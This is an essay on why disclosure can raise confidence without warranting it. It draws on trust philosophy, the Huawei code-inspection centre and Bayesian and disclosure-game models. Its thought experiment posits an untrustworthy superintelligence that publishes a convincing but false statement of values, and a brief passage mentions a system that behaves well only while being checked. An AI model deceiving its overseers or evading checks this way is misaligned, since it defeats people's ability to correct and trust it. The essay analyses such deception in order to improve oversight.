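# Transparency without trust: when disclosure produces confidence without warrant

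## Disclosure, trust and warranted confidence

Companies publish their accounts, governments publish what they spend, and AI developers publish descriptions of how they train and test their systems. Disclosure, which means making information about oneself or one's system available to others, usually serves both to inform people and to win their confidence. But it can make people more confident in whoever made the disclosure without helping them judge whether that confidence is warranted. Philosophers of trust, critics of institutional openness and psychologists have each worked on parts of this problem, which takes an extreme form with advanced AI.

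Imagine two superintelligences, AIs that greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. One is trustworthy and the other is not. Each publishes its complete code and a statement of its values, in which it promises to keep humans safe and leave the major decisions to them. Everyone who reads both publications, including professors of computer science, finds them equally convincing. The untrustworthy AI may have lied in its statement, or it may have published nothing false and relied on the length and difficulty of the rest. Either way, a reader who came to trust the trustworthy AI by studying its publication would have trusted the other just as firmly, and for the same reasons, if they had read the other publication instead.

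### What "publishing the code" means

A programmer can generally learn what an ordinary program does by reading its source code. If a bank's software refuses withdrawals above a certain sum, some line in it names the sum, and a programmer can find that line. Neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, are different because their behavior depends mostly on a very large table of numbers, called weights. Engineers write a fairly short program that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training data.

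The program can be very short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy presents one in *microgpt* that trains a small language model and then runs it, in 200 lines of plain Python. "Everything else is just efficiency," he says. The model learns from a list of names and makes up plausible new ones. According to the summary on xskill, a site that reposts the piece, it has 4,192 adjustable numbers, while a real chatbot has billions. Willison reports in *nanochat* that Karpathy also built a complete ChatGPT-style system, including a web interface, in around 8,000 lines. A competent programmer could read them in a matter of days.

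Nobody reads a model's weights one by one. Reading a billion of them at one per second would take nearly 32 years, and the reader would know only a long list of decimals. Reading the short program that trains the model would not help much either, because what the model does also depends on its training data. Karpathy's 200-line program, for example, produces a model that invents names if trained on names, or recipes if trained on recipes. Researchers do learn about weights, but in a way closer to physiology than to reading, by running experiments and using specialised software.

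If superintelligences resemble present systems, the two in the example could run identical code and differ only in their weights. Publishing the code would therefore be useful only if each published its weights as well. The statement of values is in ordinary language and might run to a few pages, so anyone can follow it, but whether the machine acts on it depends on the weights, which nobody reads.

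### Disclosure and transparency

Disclosure is an act, while transparency is the state of being open to inspection, whether or not anyone inspects or understands. A firm that issues one press release about its safety tests has disclosed something without being transparent. A town council that keeps all its files in an unlocked basement is transparent even if no one reads them. The briefing note *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) describes transparency as "only a matter of putting content in the public domain".

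"Disclosure" and "transparency" both describe what the provider of information does. Neither word covers how the audience interprets that information or whether they can check it. The two superintelligences might be equally transparent, with every weight disclosed.

### Reliance and trust

The basic notion on the audience's side is reliance, which means acting on the expectation that something will behave in a certain way. People rely on chairs, bus timetables and each other. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus some further element, but they disagree about what that element is.

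Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the starting point for much of the modern discussion, holds that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. Suppose someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. The customers may have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying, counting on the shopkeeper's interest in profit and the next poisoner's fear of the new security guards. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier writes. Trusting the shopkeeper would also mean counting on the shopkeeper to want them safe.

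Trust differs from mere reliance in what happens when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reviews two objections to explaining trust in terms of goodwill. First, people seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers bear them any particular goodwill. Second, a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

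Katherine Hawley defines trust in terms of commitment. In the definition that *Trusting What Ought to Happen* (Tallant, 2022) quotes from her 2014 article, trusting a person with a task means believing that she is committed to it and relying on her to keep that commitment. Distrusting her means believing that she has the commitment but not relying on her to meet it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells Hawley's example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. Someone who lives off the leftovers relies on the colleague. If the two plan their lunches together and one day the food does not appear, that person can reasonably feel betrayed.

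Hawley's account also allows for cases where neither trust nor distrust makes sense. If two armed strangers meet in a Wild West desert where everyone knows no rules hold, each may try to predict whether the other will shoot. But neither has promised anything, so on Hawley's view a stranger who shoots displays many vices but not untrustworthiness.

This bears on the two superintelligences. A machine that had never indicated how it meant to treat people would be rather like the stranger in the desert, though the comparison is inexact because Hawley allows commitments to be implicit or to come with a role. Once the machine publishes a statement of values, it has made a commitment, so people can trust or distrust it and later accuse it of betrayal. Publishing the weights creates no such commitment, though it provides material from which someone might, in principle, work out whether the machine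 will keep its word.

Tallant's counterexample shows that Hawley's definition of trust lacks a condition. Elizabeth has ordered food for an important dinner and learns, too late to change plans, that the caterers are sincere but hopeless. She still believes they have a commitment to deliver on time, and she still relies on them because she has no alternative. But she plainly doesn't trust them any more, because she no longer expects them to manage it. To include this expectation and leave room for both Baier and Hawley, we can define trust as relying on an agent and expecting it to honour a commitment or show goodwill.

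The expectation can also exist without reliance. Another of Tallant's characters is sure that an online shop would deliver by Christmas but buys locally to support the neighbourhood. Tallant calls this trust, and Kelsall, who keeps Hawley's commitments but drops reliance from the definition, would agree. "Confidence" is a convenient name for the expectation, whether or not anyone relies on it. A public reading a superintelligence's publication would form its confidence before deciding what to hand over to the system.

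It is debatable whether a machine can be trusted at all. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", which excludes chairs but could include a superintelligence with aims of its own. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* rejects that restriction and holds that a climber trusts a rope by no longer thinking about whether it is reliable. Nguyen's definition matters here because people who have stopped asking whether a machine is safe may say they trust it, whatever they think of its goodwill.

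### Trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude one party takes towards another, while trustworthiness is a property the other party has or lacks regardless of what anyone believes. Onora O'Neill has insisted on this distinction for much of her career. In a talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls the popular goal of having more trust "a stupid aim". The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernie Madoff had plenty of trust. O'Neill would rather see more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy, so she starts by asking whether a given person is competent, honest and reliable in a given matter. One might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

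Trustworthiness requires competence as much as honesty. Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, describes people who are very nice but untrustworthy, such as someone who cannot refuse a request and so misses every deadline, or someone who sincerely overestimates his own abilities. Baier gives the example of a well-meaning babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and paints it.

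An untrustworthy superintelligence may be honest. It might believe its own statement but be wrong about what it can safely do, or it might be so eager to care for people that it takes over matters they never entrusted to it. A dishonest one is harder for a reader to judge, though. O'Neill points out in *A Point of View* that the untrustworthy have to pretend to be trustworthy, and so they withhold or doctor the evidence. A superintelligence that pretended well would probably publish a statement resembling a trustworthy one's.

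### Warranted confidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which trust in an agent can be warranted. Trust is well-grounded if the agent is trustworthy, and justified if it is rational, for instance because the truster has good evidence. Readers who trust the trustworthy superintelligence have well-grounded trust, but they are right by luck, like someone who checks a stopped clock at the correct minute.

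The clock-watcher's belief has no connection to the fact. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) requires such a connection, defining trust in an AI as warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it. One can test for this, at least in a thought experiment, by making the system less trustworthy and seeing whether people's trust changes. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adopts the same idea and concludes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

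Confidence is warranted when it rests on evidence of trustworthiness and would have been lower had the agent been untrustworthy. Confidence in either superintelligence is unwarranted, because readers would be just as confident if one were exchanged for the other.

This is a stricter standard than some philosophers set for reasonable trust. Baier asks for good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill, "or at least the absence of good grounds for expecting their ill will". Readers of the untrustworthy machine's publication could easily meet that second condition, because they found nothing alarming in it. The weaker condition seems adequate for trusting a stranger who gives directions in a foreign city, but much less so when the other party is much cleverer than its audience and may have hidden anything alarming.

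Still, warrant requires much less than proof. O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that people need trust precisely because all guarantees are incomplete, and that some trust will therefore be misplaced. The definition requires only that confidence respond to whether an agent is trustworthy, so warranted confidence can occasionally be mistaken.

Confidence may be high or low, and the audience may or may not have evidence that would warrant high confidence. That gives four combinations.

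| | Warrant present | Warrant absent |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | People trust an agent on evidence that an untrustworthy one would probably have failed to supply | People trust an agent although an untrustworthy one would have convinced them just as well |
| **Low confidence** | People refuse to trust an agent despite good evidence in its favour | People withhold trust because they have no good evidence in the agent's favour |

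Readers persuaded by the two publications belong in the top right-hand cell, which represents high confidence without warrant. The term "transparency without trust" describes this combination.

Low confidence can also be a mistake. O'Neill and Bardrick ask for both well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust. Research on automation similarly distinguishes misuse, when people rely on a system more than it merits, from disuse, when they fail to use a good one. A public that rejected the trustworthy superintelligence despite strong evidence in its favor would forgo any medical or scientific advances the system could have produced.

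Even people who reason well can turn away a trustworthy agent. If they have only two equally convincing publications to go on, it is sensible to be cautious about both machines. That caution keeps out the untrustworthy machine, but it also keeps out the trustworthy one, which has done nothing wrong and has no way, within the example, to show it. Trusting both would let both in. No general attitude, generous or suspicious, gets both machines right, because that requires evidence that differs between them.

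### Why people expect openness to produce trust

The classic defenders of openness thought it would supply such evidence. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, argued in an essay on publicity from around 1791 that a legislature should conduct its business in public. He thought members who knew they were being watched would have a constant reason to do their duty, and the public would have confidence in them because it saw them do it. He also thought secrecy was a reason for suspicion, because only people who dreaded being seen would hide. Louis Brandeis, the American lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court, wrote in 1913 that sunlight is said to be "the best of disinfectants". He wanted bankers to tell investors what commissions they took on the securities they sold.

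In both men's arguments, openness makes misconduct riskier, so more agents behave well (O'Neill and Bardrick grant that transparency creates such incentives), and it lets people see the record and adjust their confidence to it. Agents with something to hide tend to stay closed, so willingness to open up is itself a good sign. By this reasoning, a superintelligence that disclosed its code and values to everyone would earn the public's confidence and would probably deserve it.

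## What makes a disclosure assessable

Bentham and Brandeis assumed that anyone who looked at an open record could tell a good one from a bad one. That was reasonable for bankers' commissions, which are sums of money, but much less so for a safety report of several hundred pages, let alone the weights of a neural network.

### From publishing to communicating

O'Neill and Bardrick complain that content in the public domain is often not "accessible, intelligible, or assessable" to people with less time or knowledge. O'Neill wants institutions to communicate instead. In an essay on press freedom published in The Independent, she argued that anyone who aims to communicate must try to be intelligible to the people they take to be their audience, and to make what they communicate assessable by them.

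A disclosure can be accessible and intelligible without being assessable. If a water company publishes its lead readings, they are accessible if customers can find them on the company's website, and intelligible if the page explains what level is dangerous. They are assessable only if customers can check whether they are true, complete and relevant, for instance by finding out where the company took its samples or by sending tap water to an independent laboratory. If the company samples only at its treatment works, every reading may be accurate but useless to a family whose lead comes from the pipe under their street.

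Whether a disclosure is assessable also depends on who is reading it. An actuary may be able to assess pension fund accounts that baffle nearly all of the fund's pensioners. In the example of the two superintelligences, the statement of values is accessible and intelligible to everyone but assessable by no one, and the weights are only accessible.

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Trust, accountability and transparency*, discuss the same problem in medicine. They treat disclosure as half of a communicative act. A person can disclose something alone, by leaving it where others might find it, but can inform someone only if that person takes it in. A surgeon who hands over a thirty-page consent form has disclosed the information, but if the patient signs without understanding it, the consent is a formality, and "bogus consent can offer only bogus justification".

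Manson and O'Neill argue that trying to fix consent by making it fuller and more explicit makes its failures worse. A patient who could not follow a thirty-page form will not follow a sixty-page one. The patient may still be right to sign because they trust the surgeon, but they had that trust before they saw the form, and the form added nothing to it.

It is not clear that disclosure rules have raised trust in practice. O'Neill's *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* notes that many British institutions faced new transparency requirements over fifteen years, and that people apparently trusted them less at the end. This is weak evidence that openness does harm, because O'Neill asks whether the decline is real, and in 2017 she judged that polls showed little change in trust. At most, it suggests that the benefit Bentham predicted has been hard to find.

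### Seeing, knowing and governing

Many demands for openness assume that observing a system gives people insight, that enough insight amounts to knowledge, and that this knowledge lets them govern the system. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) criticises these assumptions, any of which can fail, and lists ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Several of these limitations help explain how an audience can become confident without warrant.

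Some limitations of transparency concern the audience. Transparency leaves individuals to find information, interpret it and work out why it matters, which assumes that they all have the time and training. They may also have no power to act on what they find. Calls for openness have achieved little against data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information, partly because it is often impossible to trace a piece of data back to its source once it has entered that market. Other limitations concern the material disclosed. A discloser can hide the important page among thousands of others, and an inspection shows only the current state of a system that may change the following week.

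Ananny and Crawford find little good empirical work to support the common belief that transparency produces trust. Research they cite suggests that confidence depends on how clear, accurate and relevant people think the information is. But people can think a false statement is accurate, particularly if it is well written.

Ananny and Crawford would rather look across a system, at the people and institutions connected with it, than inside it. Bowen (2025) reviewed the literature in *Why risky and amoral 'transparency' fails as a lone ethical concept* and found that scholars in many disciplines also have misgivings about transparency. Still, Ananny and Crawford's argument shows only that looking inside a system is not enough. They accept that looking inside can provide insight and prompt further investigation.

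Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and governments keep systems secret, most people cannot read code, and learning systems reach their results in ways that do not fit human reasoning. Publishing everything removes only the secrecy. People who cannot read code can learn to, or hire someone who can, but the mismatch with human reasoning remains even for an expert with full access to the system. Imagine a spam filter that has learned a small positive or negative number for each of fifty thousand words and blocks any message whose total is too high. An engineer could read every number and check the sum, and still be unable to explain why a particular message was blocked in a way its sender would recognise as a reason.

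Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, disagrees, arguing that algorithms are fundamentally understandable because people design them for a purpose, and others can examine that purpose and the results even if they can't follow the computation in between. This is convincing for the spam filter, because anyone can count the genuine messages it blocked. It is less helpful for detecting a system that has a purpose its designers did not intend and behaves well while people are checking its results.

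### Why source code is neither necessary nor sufficient

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) considers software that picks tax returns for audit, approves loans or grants visas. It argues that whoever runs such software should be accountable for its decisions, meaning that they must explain them to someone who can question the decisions, judge them and impose consequences. It also argues that publishing the source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary for this accountability.

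Disclosing source code is insufficient partly because laypeople cannot read it and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Experts can also run the program, but they then see only how it handles the inputs they thought to try. Mathematically, no general method can work out how every possible program will behave. If the program uses machine learning, as Karpathy's name generator does, the code contains the learning method but not the rule that the machine learned.

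People who understand a rule can still doubt whether it was followed. A traveller pulled aside by airport staff may have read the published rule for random searches and still wonder whether they were selected under that rule or on an officer's whim.

Kroll and colleagues use cryptography to show that an agency need not publish its rule. Before deciding any cases, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment to the rule. The commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that no one can read the rule inside and the agency cannot swap it for another without breaking the seal. After each decision, the agency supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker verify mathematically that the committed rule produced this result from this person's data, without revealing the rule or the data. A tax office could therefore prove that it had followed its rule for choosing audits without showing tax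 cheats how to avoid being audited.

"Accountable Algorithms" uses the term "procedural regularity" to mean that an agency applied an announced set of rules consistently in each case. One of its examples is the American diversity visa lottery. Someone with the complete source code for the draw could not tell an honest run from a rigged one, because a list of losing numbers looks equally random either way.

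Procedural regularity protects people from an agency that breaks its own rule, but not from a bad rule, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. A lender might prove that it applied the same unjust formula to every applicant. Kim (2017) replies in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory results. Such tools also work far better if designers build them in from the start than if someone adds them later.

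### Five questions to ask of a disclosure

These arguments suggest five questions to ask of any disclosure. The water company can serve as an example again.

1. Is it complete? The company may have left out the streets with the worst readings.
2. Is it what actually runs? The readings may describe a reservoir that the company stopped using last spring.
3. Can the audience understand it? A column of figures in micrograms per litre is no help to someone who does not know the safe limit.
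4. Can the audience test it? Customers need some way of taking samples and having a laboratory analyse them.
5. Can anyone act on the result? If customers cannot change supplier and no regulator can order new pipes, they will go on drinking the same water.

The order matters because an early failure undermines what comes after it. Customers who test water from the wrong reservoir won't learn whether their own water is safe, however careful they are. A disclosure must also be complete and up to date, and its audience must be able to check that it is. Otherwise, a company that left things out would look just as good to them. Acting on the result goes beyond assessment, but a company has little to fear from scrutiny if its readers can't act on what they find.

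### The centre that inspected Huawei's code

Few disclosures have had better reviewers than the source code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. British networks used a lot of that equipment, and in November 2010, under an agreement with the government, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury to examine it. Huawei owned the centre, but the forty or so staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and Ernst & Young audited their independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. From 2014 an Oversight Board reported annually to the government on whether the arrangement was working. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

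In its *2016 Annual Report*, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, the board offered "only limited assurance", according to The Independent's *Huawei poses security risk to UK telecoms network, British spies warn*, because it could not trace the code the centre had examined to the software in British networks.

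Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Binaries are extremely hard to read, so inspectors read the source code. They can then compile it themselves and compare the result with the binary on the deployed equipment, a check known as binary equivalence. This works only if they have all the source code and the same tools and settings, and if the tools produce the same output every time.

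The centre did not have all the source code when the HCSEC Oversight Board gave its favourable verdict in 2016. The centre had first attempted the comparison in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. The board may have had other grounds for confidence in 2016, such as the way operators shielded their networks, but it could not have known that the centre had read what the networks were running.

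Inspectors had Huawei's full source code but could not tie it to the software that British operators ran. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes a chaotic process for turning source code into products. Some of Huawei's tools could give different outputs from the same source. The virtual machines on which it built its software contained leftovers from earlier builds, and components with apparently identical version numbers differed significantly. The only version that inspectors could tie to its source code was a repeatable build of one broadband product, which no British operator could install because it depended on things their networks did not have. The NCSC also had limited confidence that Huawei itself understood what any given build contained.

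The NCSC believed that poor engineering, not Chinese state interference, had caused the defects. But the inspectors were hardly better placed than if someone had been hiding something, and a supplier who wanted to add an extra feature to the binary could have used the muddle to hide it.

By the end of 2019 the centre had verified binary equivalence for eight builds, but the board gave only limited assurance. A match shows that inspectors have read the right code, but Huawei's code was often bad. In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators, including elementary ones such as default passwords. Some of the code was also misleading. Programmers should replace certain functions that are prone to security faults with safe versions. The board had reported in 2018 that Huawei's code in places redefined the safe functions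 as unsafe ones, so a reader would see the safe name while the equipment ran the unsafe function. The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

The number of versions made all this harder to understand. In 2019 Britain's four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei claimed that they came from a global product line, but the board had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not use inspections from other countries.

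The centre could test far more than an ordinary reader of a public disclosure could. Its staff experimented on copies of operators' networks and wrote software to scan code that was too long to read in full. The centre could also get problems fixed, though not always quickly. In 2016 it described many of the problems with Huawei's build process. Huawei rejected the findings, but later work confirmed them. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and the NCSC required Huawei to rewrite the code responsible. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but in doing so added a command that switched off other defences.

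The government could also choose to do without Huawei. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain products because it feared that new American trade restrictions would prevent it from giving sufficient assurance about them. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products during 2020. It also stated that the NCSC must be free to choose which products the centre examined, after a contractual matter had limited that freedom in practice. If a supplier can influence what inspectors look at, even an honest and skilful inspection may miss the worst product.

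The board took the discovery of so many problems as a sign that the arrangement was working. That interpretation is fair for the later years, when the board's confidence fell as the evidence got worse, as warranted confidence should. The board also explained that it could give even limited assurance only because the inspectors knew the defects fairly well. The interpretation is harder to defend for the early years, when the board was more confident and had less evidence.

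Huawei's code could be assessed without being published. The company showed it to a few dozen people in a secure building, who probably learned more than millions would have learned by downloading it.

AI developers would find it harder still to show that what they disclose is what runs. Engineers can recompile a program in minutes or hours, but retraining a large model would be very expensive and unlikely to yield exactly the same weights. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can run and test them, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the company's own service uses those weights.

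### The objection that this asks more of machines than of people

Few human institutions would do well on all five questions, so it may seem unfair to ask them of machines. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people apply a double standard, demanding an unrealistic degree of transparency from automated decisions, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Judges explain their decisions by giving reasons, without having to describe the brain activity behind them, and Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations of roughly that kind should be enough from a machine.

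The Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* similarly argues against holding AI to transparency requirements that people are neither able nor willing to impose on human minds. It quotes the investor Vijay Pande, who says that human intelligence "itself is — and always has been — a black box".

There is some truth in this. The reasons a judge gives for a ruling may not be the ones that led to it, so human explanations can also fail to describe how a decision was actually made. It would also be harmful to ban a diagnostic program with an excellent record because no one could explain it, and leave patients with a doctor who gives clear explanations but worse diagnoses.

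But none of the five questions requires a brain scan. Auditors and appeal courts often ask all of them about government departments. People can also accept less explanation from an official because they have so much other evidence. They know roughly what human beings want and how they tend to lie. They can question the official's former colleagues, and they know that the official can handle only so many cases in a day and has a superior with the power of dismissal. People may have little of this evidence about an unfamiliar machine, in which case its disclosure has to supply more. In both cases, people's confidence should depend on whether the official or the machine deserves it.

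A machine's decisions are also sometimes easier to examine than a person's. Kroll and colleagues point out that human biases can be difficult to find, whereas an agency can declare a program's rules in advance and let others verify afterwards that it followed them. Running a program on the same case a thousand times, changing only the defendant's surname, might take an afternoon, and no one can do this with a judge. The Niskanen Center itself accepts that important decisions by complex algorithms might call for an error analysis or a proof of procedural regularity, neither of which defendants usually get from a judge.

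## When a disclosure counts as evidence

Few disclosures pass or fail the five questions outright. A customer who sends tap water to a laboratory has some chance of catching a water company that is hiding lead, and the greater that chance, the more a clean report should reassure people.

### How far a clean report should raise confidence

Suppose a hundred water companies each publish a clean report. Fifty of them are trustworthy and fifty are hiding something. Chemists then examine every report. They never find fault with a trustworthy company, and they catch nine in ten of the others. That exposes forty-five companies and leaves fifty-five, of which fifty are trustworthy. A customer who knows only that their supplier is one of the fifty-five should be about 91% confident that it is trustworthy.

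If the chemists catch only one untrustworthy company in ten, they expose five. Of the 95 companies that remain, 50 are trustworthy, so the customer should be about 53% confident that any one of them is. If the chemists catch none, the customer's confidence should stay at 50%, where it was before the companies published. Readers of the two superintelligences' publications are in this second position.

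The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let p be the prior, which is the probability that an agent is trustworthy before anyone looks at its disclosure. Let d be the detection probability, which is the chance that someone who examines a faulty disclosure will find the fault. If a trustworthy agent's disclosure always looks good, then the probability that an agent is trustworthy, given that its disclosure looks good, is

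p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

| Detection probability (d) | Confidence if p = 0.5 | Confidence if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The right-hand column is for an audience that starts out suspicious. Even a very good examination brings such people only to about even odds.

A disclosure supports trust only to the extent that it is more likely to look good when it comes from a trustworthy agent than from an untrustworthy one. Let d be the chance that the disclosure would reveal an untrustworthy agent's fault. If d is 0.9, a trustworthy agent's disclosure is ten times as likely to look good as an untrustworthy agent's, but if d is 0.1, it is only about 1.1 times as likely. Another thousand pages from a company strengthen the evidence only if they make a fault easier to find, and they may well make it harder.

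Assuming that trustworthy agents always look good overstates how much a clean record shows, because honest companies report their own failures. Suppose fifteen of the fifty trustworthy water companies report a burst main or a failed test that puts customers off, while the chemists catch only five of the fifty untrustworthy ones. That leaves thirty-five trustworthy companies and forty-five untrustworthy ones with clean records. A customer should be about 44% confident that a company with a clean record is trustworthy, which is lower than the 50% prior they would have relied on if it had published nothing.

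Readers can also be wrong about d, even when everything in the disclosure is true. Someone who expects to catch nine faults in ten, but would catch only one, will end up 91% confident when the evidence warrants 53%.

### What people can infer from the decision to disclose

So far, the customer's confidence has depended on what examiners find in the reports. But an untrustworthy company may also prefer not to publish at all, because a report gives the chemists something to check.

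Suppose an untrustworthy agent gains B if people believe its disclosure and loses C if someone finds the fault, which happens with probability d. Its average gain from publishing is (1 − d)B − dC. If it gains nothing by staying silent, it will publish only when that average is positive, which means when d is below B/(B + C). For example, a fraudulent investment fund might gain £1 million from investors who believe its accounts and lose £9 million in fines if an auditor detects the fraud. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so the fund does better to withhold its accounts if auditors catch more than one such fraud in ten.

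An investor who knows this can learn something from the fact that a fund has published its accounts. Suppose auditors catch one fraud in five. Their clean verdict alone would raise the investor's confidence that a fund is honest from 50% to only 56%. But a detection probability of 0.2 is twice the threshold, so a fraudulent fund that has weighed the risk will not publish. The investor can then be nearly certain that a fund with public accounts is honest, even without reading them. Mediocre auditors can therefore deter fraudulent funds from publishing even if they miss most of the frauds they examine.

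Fraudulent funds differ in what they stand to gain and in how good they think the auditors are, so some will publish anyway. If all fifty honest funds publish and the risk of getting caught deters forty of the fifty fraudulent ones, an investor who reads none of the disclosures should be 83% confident that a fund that has published is honest.

A disclosure can be evidence of trustworthiness even to people who cannot understand it. Most people with a pension have never read the accounts of the companies it invests in, and many could not follow them. It is still reasonable for them to have more confidence in a company that publishes audited accounts than in one that refuses, because an untrustworthy company would probably have published nothing, and they would then have trusted it less.

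### When that inference fails

The inference holds if and only if the detection probability is above B/(B + C), the agent knows its own faults and roughly how likely someone is to find them, the agent is free to stay silent, and the audience has grounds for believing all this.

A large penalty can make up for a low detection probability. If examiners catch one fault in a thousand, the penalty must be at least 999 times the gain. But if they can't catch any, no penalty is large enough, because the agent never expects to face it.

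A penalty may also be smaller than it looks. A company that goes bankrupt pays only what it has left, and an executive may have retired by the time anyone finds the fault. In the extreme case, the agent gains so much power from being trusted that no one can punish it afterwards. C is then close to zero and the threshold close to 1, so the agent will publish unless someone is almost certain to find the fault first. A very large gain also brings the threshold close to 1. With B = 99 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.99.

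Deterrence works only on agents who know they have something to hide. Tallant's sincere but incompetent caterers would probably have let anyone inspect their kitchen. Similarly, an AI developer that wrongly believes its model is safe has no reason to fear publishing its test results, so its willingness to publish is evidence of honesty but little evidence of competence.

If the law requires every company to publish, the untrustworthy ones will publish too, so customers learn nothing from the fact that a company has published and have to judge what the disclosure contains. A compulsory disclosure may be very useful to people who can assess it, but it doesn't give everyone else the indirect evidence that a voluntary one does.

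The audience's own beliefs also need some basis. An investor who would assume that auditors are competent even if they weren't is right only by luck when they are. A record of auditors finding faults and companies being penalized for them would be a better basis. The several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues that inspectors reported in Huawei's code in 2018 reflected badly on the code, but they were also good evidence that the inspectors were examining it and could find problems.

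Auditors may not keep looking, either. If only honest funds publish, auditors find nothing, and someone will soon propose cutting their budget. A cut makes fraud less likely to be detected, and fraudulent funds begin to publish. So the risk of detection can't deter every fraudulent fund for long unless someone keeps paying auditors to check accounts that are nearly all honest.

People who could find a fault may even have a reason to ignore the disclosure. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied a "beauty contest", a game in which players do better if their choices match other players', much as an investor profits from anticipating what other investors will pay. Players could choose to analyse an additional disclosure. Qu and colleagues proved that in some circumstances players who could understand it will ignore it, in order to match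 players who could not. In laboratory experiments, the wish to match others made capable subjects less likely to analyse the disclosure, especially if they believed that few others would understand it. On a stock market, then, a difficult disclosure may deter professionals as well as amateurs.

### Why silence can count as bad news

The fraudulent fund in the example could stay silent without losing anything. Bentham would have objected that silence is suspicious. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, buyers will assume the worst about a seller who stays silent.

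In a simple example, ten sellers offer goods of quality 1 to 10, one at each level. Each can prove its quality or say nothing, but cannot lie. At first, buyers assume that a silent seller is average, at 5.5, so every seller from 6 upwards does better by proving its quality. Buyers notice that the silent sellers now range only from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers 4 and 5 disclose too. The average falls to 2, which leads seller 3 to disclose, and then to 1.5, which leads seller 2 to do the same. Only the worst seller gains nothing by disclosing, and buyers can now infer its quality from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

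Unravelling happens only if sellers know their own quality and buyers know that they do. If some sellers have never tested their goods, a seller who knows his are bad can stay silent and pass for one of them. Sellers must also be able to prove their quality without much expense or risk. A trustworthy AI developer might keep its model's weights secret to prevent theft, and buyers could then infer little about its character from its silence. Buyers must also understand the proof, agree on what counts as good and be suspicious enough of silence, and sellers must expect that suspicion.

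These conditions often fail. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) reviews the economic literature and reports that voluntary disclosure is common in many industries but far from complete. The explanations it lists include the cost of disclosing and a seller's incentive not to find out the quality of what it sells. For example, a manufacturer that suspects its product is dangerous may decide not to test it.

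In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers cannot lie. When agents can publish something false, suspicion of silence gives untrustworthy ones more reason to publish. Suppose a silent agent loses S because people shun it. An untrustworthy agent will then publish whenever d is below (B + S)/(B + C). With B = 1 and C = 9, raising S from 0 to 1 raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2. Auditors who catch 15% of frauds would deter this agent if it lost nothing by staying silent, but with S = 1 it will publish. If the public becomes more suspicious of silence, examiners therefore need to catch more frauds, or more untrustworthy agents will publish.

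### Silence and complexity in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment that tested whether people treat silence as bad news. In each pair of subjects, the sender saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it, and the receiver guessed what it was. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when those guesses were high, so a sender with a low number had a reason to keep quiet.

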